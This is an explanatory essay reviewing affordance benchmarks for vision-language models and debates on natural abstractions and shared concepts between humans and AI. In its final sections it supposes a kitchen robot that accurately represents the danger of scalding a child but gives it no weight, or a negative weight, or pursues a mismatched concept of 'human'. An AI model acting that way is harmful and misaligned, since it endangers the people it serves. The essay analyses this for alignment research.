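*PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) tests how well vision-language models understand properties, affordances and constraints, which the researchers regard as prerequisites for handling objects. It reports significant gaps in their understanding. The affordance part covers 115 kinds of object. For each kind, one annotator listed up to three of the most common affordances. For a chair, these were sitting, climbing and putting things on it.

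Limiting the list to three affordances makes scoring practical, but it records only the ones the annotator put first. A model that answered with sitting, propping a door open and hanging up a coat would match only one of the three listed for a chair, even though each answer is true of most chairs. The labels also apply to kinds of object rather than individual objects, so a chair with a cracked leg still counts as sittable. And they don't always refer to the same agent. "Sittable" concerns people, while Gundawar and colleagues define "graspable" by what a standard robot gripper can hold.

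The constraints come closer to testing whether an action is possible in a particular situation. In one simulated scene, a robot has to pick up a block that is supporting another block, and in others the object is out of reach or part of an unstable pile. The 120 simulated images show 40 arrangements from three angles each, so they contain fewer than 120 independent cases. Another 100 scenarios use photographs from a humanoid robot working at a table.

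### Right answers without the picture

A model may score well on an affordance test without recognising the affordance from the image. *GroundBench* (Sattigeri, 2026) tested for this with 19 objects that have moving parts, such as a washing machine with a door and buttons. The model had to choose an action, such as pushing or pulling, from a list of eleven. Sattigeri varied how much the prompt revealed about the relevant part, then repeated the questions without the picture. The table shows how many of the 19 GPT-5 answered correctly.

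| Information about the part | With picture | Without picture |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 10 | 11 |
| Name | 13 | 17 |
| Name and location | 17 | 17 |
| Name, location and how it moves | 15 | 17 |

A program that always gave the most common answer would score 10. Knowing the part's location didn't help GPT-5 beat that score, even though it could reproduce the location almost perfectly. Knowing the part's name did help, but every part with the same name in this set takes the same action. A reader can therefore answer "push" for "slider button" from the name alone, and GPT-5 did at least as well without the image.

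Each model answered each question once, so a difference of four objects could be partly luck. The results also differed for GPT-4o mini. Given the name and location, it got 16 right with the picture and 9 without it, so the picture seems to have helped. The third model, GPT-5 mini, changed little either way.

Sattigeri also asked the models about a different part of the same object, to test whether they were just giving each object's usual action. GPT-5 switched to the right action in 86 per cent of 74 cases. It failed all nine cases in which the right action changed from pushing to lifting straight up. But GPT-5 hardly ever used the label for lifting, so these failures may reflect a bias against that label rather than a mistake about the part. Nobody repeated this experiment without the picture, so GPT-5 may again have needed only the name of the part to answer correctly.

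Knowledge of what a button is for is still knowledge of a canonical affordance, even if it comes from the button's name, and a kitchen robot needs plenty of it. Such knowledge fails when a particular object differs from others with the same name, as the cracked chair does. Benchmarks that assign one typical action to each kind of part can't show whether a model would detect the difference.

### Robots with a different shape from ours

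In the experiments so far, the models could mostly assume an ordinary human body. In *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026) instead described a robot's body in the prompt. One robot is a cylinder, 30 cm wide and 50 cm high, that can scoop objects off the ground if they weigh less than a kilogram and are no wider than the robot. The other five can push, pick, lift, cut or collect. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were given images from a robot's camera and listed the objects on which the robot could use its skill. The data contained 774 labelled appearances of 100 kinds of object, with about two-thirds of the appearances in material from a video generator.

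The researchers compared each list with labels that people had made, and counted true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). They combined these into a score that is 1 for a perfect list:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Jones and colleagues also asked the models about a humanoid robot with the same capabilities as a person, which makes this part of the study close to a test of human affordances. Claude scored 0.53, GPT-5 0.51 and Gemini 0.36. These scores are low partly because the labels covered only pushing, picking and lifting. The models often answered that the robot could throw a tennis ball or squeeze a stuffed toy. Those answers are sensible, but a model that gave them instead of "push" got a false negative. Jones and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that people should judge whether each answer is correct, instead of comparing it with a fixed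 list.

With the other robots, the models gave fewer actions outside the list and were better at identifying what the robot could push. Gemini had the best average, at 0.5. For most robots, the models produced few false positives and many false negatives, and Jones and colleagues conclude that VLMs are conservative. They consider this good for safety, though it means the models overlook things a robot could do.

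The number of positive labels suggests another explanation for part of this pattern.

| Robot's skill | Labelled appearances that afford it |
|---|---|
| Push | 735 |
| Pick | 533 |
| Collect | 507 |
| Scoop | 499 |
| Cut | 253 |
| Lift | 11 |

(The figure for cutting is the published total minus the other figures.) If the models judged all 774 appearances for every robot, a false positive about pushing was possible in only 39 of them. A program that always answered yes would score 0.97 for that robot and average about 0.65 over the six. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, which had to find and name the objects themselves, and the researchers may have averaged differently. But a low number of false positives means little for pushing, where almost every answer should be yes.

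The models had many more chances to accept unsuitable objects in the cutting and lifting tasks, and they did so. The cutting robot could cut only paper, plastic and wood, but the models proposed a golf ball, a screwdriver and a pot of paint. Many screwdrivers have plastic handles, so one or two of these choices may be defensible. The lifting robot could lift only things above its own body, but GPT-5 and Claude listed objects on the ground. Gemini mostly avoided this mistake. The experiment therefore gives a family little assurance that a model will reject unsuitable objects.

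The models also did better with food, litter and sports equipment than with construction materials. Jones and colleagues attribute this to training data full of people handling the first three. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the training data to test it. The gap may also reflect how easy the objects are to recognise from a low camera.

### Personas and empty answers

If a model represents affordances relative to people's abilities, its answers should change in sensible ways when the person changes. *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (Farzulla, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study that seemed to find a very large change. Farzulla had shown a Qwen model 479 photographs and asked what they offered a chef, a child, a wheelchair user and so on, with seven prompts in all. The average word overlap between answers to different prompts was only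 0.095 (the number of words in both answers divided by the number in either). He concluded that more than 90 per cent of the model's description of a scene depended on context.

The low figure was partly an error in handling missing data. Of 3,213 usable records, 363 contained an empty list of objects, and the software gave every comparison with an empty list an overlap of zero. Such comparisons made up a fraction *q* = 0.22 of the total, so

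$$J_{\text{reported}}=(1-q)\,J_{\text{nonempty}}\approx 0.78\times 0.121\approx 0.095$$

where *J* is the average overlap. Most of the empty lists, 307 of them, were answers to the chef prompt. That prompt asked specifically about cooking, so an empty list may sometimes have been correct for a photograph with nothing to cook with. The records don't distinguish such answers from failures to respond.

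The overlap is still low (0.121) without the empty lists, but Farzulla no longer treats this as a percentage of meaning. The measure counts "couch" and "sofa" as completely different. The seven prompts also asked different questions, so their answers would have differed even if the model had ignored who was asking. He also withdrew his claim that the model had a distinct "Culinary Manifold", a pattern in its answers that supposedly represented cooking. About two-thirds of the chef's answers in that analysis were blank. These identical blanks had produced most of the pattern, which became much weaker when he left them out.

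Farzulla then ran a better experiment with 48 new photographs. Each prompt asked for three visible objects and a plausible use for each, from the perspective of an adult observer, a chef, a security professional or a wheelchair user. He used two wordings of every prompt and ran each one twice with different random seeds. Another program measured how much the answers differed in meaning, scoring identical answers 0.

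| What differed between two answers | Qwen3.5-9B | LLaVA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.315 | 0.284 |
| Wording | 0.300 | 0.311 |
| Random seed | 0.295 | 0.341 |
| Photograph | 0.861 | 0.859 |

Changing the photograph had by far the largest effect. For Qwen, changing the persona had slightly more effect than rerunning the same prompt with a different seed, and about as much as rephrasing it. For LLaVA, changing the persona had less effect than either. These averages cover only the photographs for which every answer was usable, 37 for Qwen and 32 for LLaVA. Without the comparisons to rephrased and rerun prompts, a distance of about 0.3 between personas might have looked like evidence that the models took the person into account.

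Farzulla stresses that this doesn't show that personas have no effect. Both models are small, and he tried only four personas and two wordings. The prompt also gave the models little reason to distinguish people's abilities. They could name an ordinary use whenever no special one applied, and a mug is for drinking whether or not the person uses a wheelchair. Because the prompt asked for uses, it also discouraged the models from saying that a flight of stairs stops a wheelchair user from going up, which is the most important answer. Nobody checked whether the uses were possible, so even a large difference between personas could have reflected stereotypes.

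### From answers to concepts

People's labels are a good standard for testing whether a model classifies scenes as people do, but a weaker one for testing whether its classifications are correct. The Amsterdam participants judged photographs without trying to cross the places shown, so their labels record what Norman calls perceived affordances. If most people wrongly thought that a frozen pond would bear their weight, a network could match their labels perfectly and still be wrong about the ice. Averaging over 22 people also hides the differences between them. If 90 per cent of them call a staircase climbable, it may be that nearly everyone can climb it with difficulty, or that a few people can't climb it at all.

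Verbal answers can be more specific to individuals, because a researcher can describe anybody in the prompt. A correct answer shows that the model can produce it from the information given, which may be only the name of a part. An omission is even harder to interpret, because a model that lists throwing a ball but not pushing it might still answer correctly if asked directly whether a person can push the ball.

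Tests would be more informative if they changed one relevant fact and kept everything else the same. A researcher could show a model photographs of steps of different heights, ask whether a woman with 80 cm legs could climb each one, and find the height at which its answer changes from yes to no. That height should drop by a predictable amount if the person described is shorter, or is the same woman with a broken leg, but it shouldn't change with her job or the colour of the steps. Farzulla recommends something similar, with verified objects and an explicit standard of what each person can do. The steps should be ones that people have tried to climb, so that the model's errors don't just reproduce those of its judges.

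A model could pass this test by estimating the height of the step and applying Warren's ratio, which may have been in its training data. That would be enough for a robot that only has to answer the question, but it would make passing weaker evidence that the model sorts the world by what people can climb when nobody mentions climbing. To investigate that, researchers would have to look for internal activity that ledges, stairs and low walls all produce while the model is doing something else. They would also have to alter this activity and check whether the model's plans changed, since a network can contain a pattern that it never uses.

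## Whether an agent with other abilities can represent human affordances

Suppose the kitchen robot has just made a cup of tea. Its gripper feels no heat, and boiling water doesn't damage it, so the robot can carry the cup as easily at 80 °C as at 40 °C. A visiting two-year-old can reach the edge of the kitchen table but not the back of the counter. The table below lists what the cup affords the robot, the woman who asked for the tea, and the child.

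| Cup of tea | Robot | Woman | Two-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C, edge of the table | carrying | carrying by the handle, burning her mouth | pulling it over, a serious scald |
| 80 °C, back of the counter | carrying | carrying by the handle, burning her mouth | nothing, because it's out of reach |
| 40 °C, edge of the table | carrying | drinking | pulling it over, getting wet |

The robot's column has the same entry in every row. If affordances depend on abilities, an agent that sorts the world by its own affordances sorts it by its own body and skills. This robot would treat the three cups as one kind of thing, and it could never learn the difference from its record of carrying them.

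*The Embodied Crossmodal Self Forms Language and Interaction*, a review of how robots learn language, notes that nothing can experience "hot" without sensors. It adds that a robot should still understand that hot things can hurt living beings, and that not everybody can lift heavy objects. One argument that a robot can do this, and that people and machines could therefore share an ontology of human affordances, has four premises:

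1. Everyday human concepts track what things afford people.
2. What things afford people is a matter of fact that an agent can learn from outside, without a human body.
3. An agent can keep these facts apart from what things afford the agent itself.
4. A capable agent that works among people has reason to learn them.

### Whether everyday concepts track human affordances

The word "hot" fits the claim well. Tea at 65 °C is hot and so is a bath at 45 °C, but an oven at 100 °C is barely warm. No single temperature separates hot things from the rest, because the boundary depends on what people do with each thing.

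Other everyday concepts fit less well. Tea and coffee offer much the same affordances to a thirsty adult, and a wedding ring matters for its history as well as its uses. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on how the concepts of advanced AI might differ from ours, gives the example of a pawn in chess. Calling a piece of wood a pawn means accepting certain rules for moving it, and nobody would have invented the concept without already having the game in mind. The premise is therefore safest for hazards, furniture and tools, which are also what a kitchen robot mostly deals with.

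In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) defend a much stronger version, arguing that a thing is a hammer only through skilled use. A description of a hammer might mention its wooden handle, but it would still be a hammer with a plastic one. In their view, people see it as a hammer because they have swung hammers, passed them to each other and watched others drive in nails. On this account, human concepts both track human affordances and arise from using them. Affordances would then be central to human ontology, but an agent that doesn't take part in human activities would have more difficulty learning that ontology.

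### Learning about burns without getting burned

People know a lot about what things afford creatures with other bodies. Many dog owners know that chocolate can poison a dog, although they eat it themselves. They learned this from vets and other owners, and ultimately from dogs that fell ill. Whether tea will scald a child depends on its temperature, how long it stays on the skin and how thick the skin is. A person born unable to feel pain could learn all of this from a book.

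Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, cite similar evidence from studies of people born with limited vision, who can represent colour concepts much as sighted people do. To test how much of human concepts a language model acquires, they had four models rate about 4,442 words on the scales that thousands of people had used. Some scales concerned general qualities, such as how exciting a word is. Others concerned how strongly people experience a thing through a particular sense, or through actions with a particular part of the body. For each scale, they checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table counts the cases in which they detected no such shortfall.

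| Type of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini together |
|---|---|---|
| General | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The models matched people least closely on action, which counts against the second premise. But the scales measure how strongly people associate a word with body parts such as the legs or torso, not what anyone can do. A model could misjudge how much people experience a flower with their torso and still know that tea scalds children. The models are also old, and GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5.

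*How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) attributes such gaps to the models' lack of direct interaction with the physical world. However, *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance. Xu and colleagues also found that models trained on images as well as text matched people more closely on visual qualities. Since neither ratings nor photographs give a model a body, at least part of the gap comes from missing information, as it did for the image networks in the Amsterdam experiments.

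Pafla and colleagues object in principle to learning affordances from labels. Engineers label a blade "cutting" and train a network to predict the label, but people can do more things with objects than any fixed set of labels covers. It is also unclear what ties the network's internal state to cutting, or keeps it tied as the world changes. They say a language model learns what an embodied agent would say without "having skin in the game", that is, without bearing the consequences of its actions.

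The robot has no skin and nothing at stake, but what tea does to a child's skin doesn't depend on whether the robot is also at risk. A vet can likewise be right that chocolate is toxic to dogs without being at risk from it. The objection is more convincing for affordances that people maintain by cooperating. In one of Pafla and colleagues' examples, patients at a clinic take numbered tickets and wait. When the screen jumps from 9 to 31, 27 and 44, they start arguing at the desk or hovering by the entrance. They sit down again only when a clerk explains that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will be emergencies, and that number 10 comes after that. What ticket 18 affords its holder changed twice within minutes. A robot that had learned about tickets from last year's records would have got this wrong, but a robot in the waiting room could have listened to the clerk. Such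 cases show that a robot has to keep learning and sometimes ask, but they don't show that it can't learn these affordances.

### Keeping two bodies apart

In a database, an engineer can keep the robot's affordances separate from the child's by giving each its own column. A trained network stores both in the same weights and might mix them up. People make this mistake too. Those wearing ankle weights lowered their estimates of how high someone else could jump. Some vision-language models made the opposite mistake when they listed objects on the ground for a robot that could lift only things above its own body. In the kitchen, a robot might treat hot tea as harmless to the child because its own gripper can hold the cup. Or, because it learned from human writing, it might wait for the cup to cool before picking it up, which would only waste time.

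A direct test would change either the robot's body or the human's, one at a time. Suppose a robot carries hot tea in a home with a two-year-old. If an engineer fits a gripper that softens at 70 °C, the robot should carry the tea differently but make the same predictions about the child. If a ten-year-old replaces the two-year-old, the robot should update its prediction about who can reach the counter and grip the cup as before. An agent that confuses the two bodies would fail at least one of these tests. Success on easy questions wouldn't be enough, because a person can tell by touch that a mug is too hot, while the robot has to rely on its model of somebody else.

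An agent also has to take account of the child's abilities when nobody has mentioned the child. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) found a difference between what language models can produce when asked for it and what they produce unprompted. They gave 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or associations for each. They sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and word associations. The models produced too many word associations and too few emotions. Across the nouns, the best model's pattern of answers correlated with people's at only about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people.

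When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models to rate words directly on qualities of this kind, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human correlation. Larger models were better at rating but not reliably better at listing. They also found internal features in two Gemma models that tracked some of these qualities, and strengthening the features made the models mention those qualities more often.

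Listing associations for abstract nouns is very different from planning how to serve tea, but a similar gap in the kitchen would be dangerous. A robot could answer correctly that hot tea scalds toddlers and still leave the cup at the edge of the table, because its instructions mentioned only tea. Of the four premises, the third has the least direct evidence.

### Natural abstractions

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, debate a more general version of the fourth premise. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He expects many kinds of agent to converge on roughly the same concepts because of how the world is built. The hypothesis also holds that people mostly use those concepts, and that the concepts summarise the information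 about a thing that matters far away from it.

A water bottle contains a vast number of molecules, but six numbers give its position and orientation. Noise wipes out most of the other details before they affect anything across the room. Wentworth also points out that babies can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are far too many ways of sorting images into apples and non-apples for a baby to choose among them by trial and error, so it must already have a short list of likely concepts.

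Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one agent's concepts must translate into another's. Let *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> be two things that both agents can observe, such as a spoonful from the top of a stirred cup of tea and one from the bottom. Let Λ be a latent variable, meaning one that an agent uses in its model but doesn't observe directly. Λ is a natural latent if

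$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

for some functions *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>. The tea's temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. Once we know it, the details of one spoonful tell us nothing more about the other, and either spoonful is enough to find it out.

Suppose two agents make the same predictions about the spoonfuls, and each has a latent variable that accounts for the connection between the spoonfuls. The first agent can be certain that its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever that is, if and only if its own variable is a natural latent. The "only if" part holds because the second agent could use one of the spoonfuls as its variable, so the first agent's variable has to be recoverable from either spoonful alone. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for conditions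 that hold only approximately.

"Too hot for a two-year-old" isn't a natural latent of the tea, because it doesn't explain why both spoonfuls are at 80 °C rather than both at 70 °C. But either spoonful alone is enough to determine whether the tea is too hot, and another of the theorems implies that anything that can be determined from either one is a function of any variable that accounts for the connection between them. A robot that tracks the temperature therefore has enough information about the tea, but it also needs the temperature at which tea scalds a child, which it can't learn from the cup.

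A robot could learn from medical records whether hot tea scalds toddlers. Suppose tea at 70 °C scalds 80 per cent of the toddlers who spill it on themselves, and two hospitals each have records of 1,000 such spills. Either hospital's records are enough to show that most spills scald. Wentworth and Lorell work through an equivalent case using two batches of 1,000 coin flips, which almost always have the same majority result unless the coin is nearly fair. Any model that accounts for the agreement between the two hospitals must therefore determine, at least approximately, whether most spills scald. This holds whatever body the robot has, which is good support for the second premise.

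The guarantee covers only what both agents observe and predict equally well. A robot without a thermometer has to judge the tea's temperature by its steam or by when the kettle boiled, and a robot that has no data about burns may make no predictions about them. The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the function from one agent's variable to the other's might be.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) traced most of his disagreement with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to this hypothesis. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that an AI's thoughts would be alien "on a staggering scale". Wentworth thinks that if human concepts can't be translated faithfully into an AI's, then people can't reliably give it goals or instructions, and a 99 per cent chance of doom is reasonable. He put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at perhaps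 10 to 20 per cent.

Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was more moderate. He expected an AI's concepts to match ours to a noticeable extent when those concepts only predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find that it had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected "increasing disalignment" as concepts come to involve affordances and actions, and much larger differences when they depend on the thinker's own internals. For example, he suggested that an AI that experiences nothing like effort might have no concept of "easy to understand", and might instead classify problems by how well seven kinds of method work on them.

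The cup of tea example supports part of this, since the robot doesn't need to distinguish 40 °C from 80 °C for its own actions. People define "scalding" by the temperature at which their own skin burns, so for them the concept depends partly on the thinker's body. But for the robot, the temperature at which a child's skin burns is a fact about its surroundings, like the melting point of butter. Wentworth gave Yudkowsky a similar answer about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" as people do, but thought that "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for any mind that predicts humans.

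This answer seems right in principle, but the results of Xu and colleagues are some evidence for Yudkowsky's view. The models were rating words on people's behalf and still did worst on action.

The discussion under Wentworth's post includes a harder case, an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. It could predict every movement of a child who pulls over a cup, including the scream, without using the concepts of a child, a cup or a burn. One participant asked why this would matter if the AI acted just as well as one that used our concepts. It matters for giving instructions, because nobody could translate "Keep hot drinks away from the children" into quantum fields or check such a translation. Nobody expects a real robot to work like this, since it would need far too much computation, but the case shows that predicting people well doesn't logically require human concepts.

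Another participant rejected natural abstraction but expected powerful AIs to understand people well. On this view, human concepts lead to some wrong predictions, so a system must use different concepts to make fewer errors. It could still model human concepts, including their flaws, just as a physicist can model what someone who has never studied physics expects a ball to do. That ability would be enough for a shared ontology of affordances.

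### What an observer has reason to distinguish

*Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) argues that an abstraction's quality depends on the questions one asks of it. A model of a cup of tea that leaves out temperature is excellent for predicting how far a robot can tilt the cup before it spills but useless for predicting whether a child will get hurt, and the tea itself doesn't determine which question to ask.

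The distinctions an agent can draw also depend on its senses. A defender of natural abstraction can answer that capable agents aren't limited to the senses they start with. People can't see infrared light, for example, but they built thermal cameras. Agents that keep extending their senses and taking on new tasks may therefore end up with much the same concepts, even if they started with very different ones. This is plausible for temperature, which is useful for many purposes, but less clear for the reach of a two-year-old, which matters only to agents that deal with two-year-olds.

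*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* makes a similar distinction. Once an AI can reliably pick out dogs or tables, a more advanced successor may have no better way to do it, so these concepts probably won't become more alien. Concepts in physics and mathematics probably will, since scientists themselves keep replacing them. An AI will probably also invent many concepts for particular purposes, as people did for chess. By this reasoning, the robot's concepts of cups and children should stay close to ours, but it could sort cups in whatever way its work requires.

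Whether the fourth premise holds therefore depends on the work the agent does. An agent that plans with a partial model can leave out whatever its intents don't involve, and a robot that served tea only to adults would have no reason to learn how far toddlers can reach. Even in a house with a toddler, the rule "put cups at the back of the counter" could be enough. The rule would fail in a kitchen where somebody had left a chair beside the counter, because a toddler could climb it. A robot that works in many homes and takes unexpected instructions has much more reason to learn that the rule is meant to keep cups out of toddlers' reach.

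Checking whether the robot has learned this is difficult. Pafla and colleagues warn that researchers can impose their own categories on a system and then mistake them for discoveries. For example, a researcher who finds a pattern of activity that appears for steaming cups might label it "danger to children" when it represents only steam. The researcher could distinguish the two by showing the robot a steaming cup on a high shelf and a lidded cup of equally hot tea at the edge of the table.

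### Representing a burn and caring about it

Suppose the robot passes every such test. It may still put the cup at the edge of the table. Say this takes 4 seconds and carries a 2 per cent chance that the child gets scalded, while the back of the counter takes 6 seconds and carries no risk. If the robot minimises the time plus *w* times the chance of a scald, it chooses the counter only when

$$6<4+0.02\,w$$

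that is, when *w* is more than 100. With *w* at 0, the robot represents the danger perfectly and ignores it. If *w* were negative, it would use the same knowledge to hurt the child. Nothing in the second, third or fourth premise determines *w*. A capable agent has reason to learn what scalds people if it needs to predict them, but it can predict them without minding what happens to them. Wentworth makes the same point about concepts for modelling humans, which he thinks could be useful for alignment so long as nobody expects an AI to "magically care about them".

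The reverse failure is just as possible. If *w* is a million but the robot estimates the chance of a scald at zero, because it has never learned that heat hurts people, it will also choose the table. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that an agent's goals are defined in terms of its own model of the world. A robot that has learned "hot drink" as "steaming mug" could carefully keep steaming mugs away from children and still hand a toddler a hot drink in a lidded travel cup. Wentworth describes the same failure on a larger scale, in which an AI wants to keep humans around but has a concept of "human" that doesn't match ours.

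Whether the robot represents the danger and how much weight it gives the danger therefore need separate tests. For the first, an experimenter can ask the robot which spot in the kitchen would be worst for the child. For the second, the experimenter can fill the cup with cold water dyed to look like tea, tell the robot it is scalding, and see where the robot puts the cup when the worst spot is also the quickest to reach.
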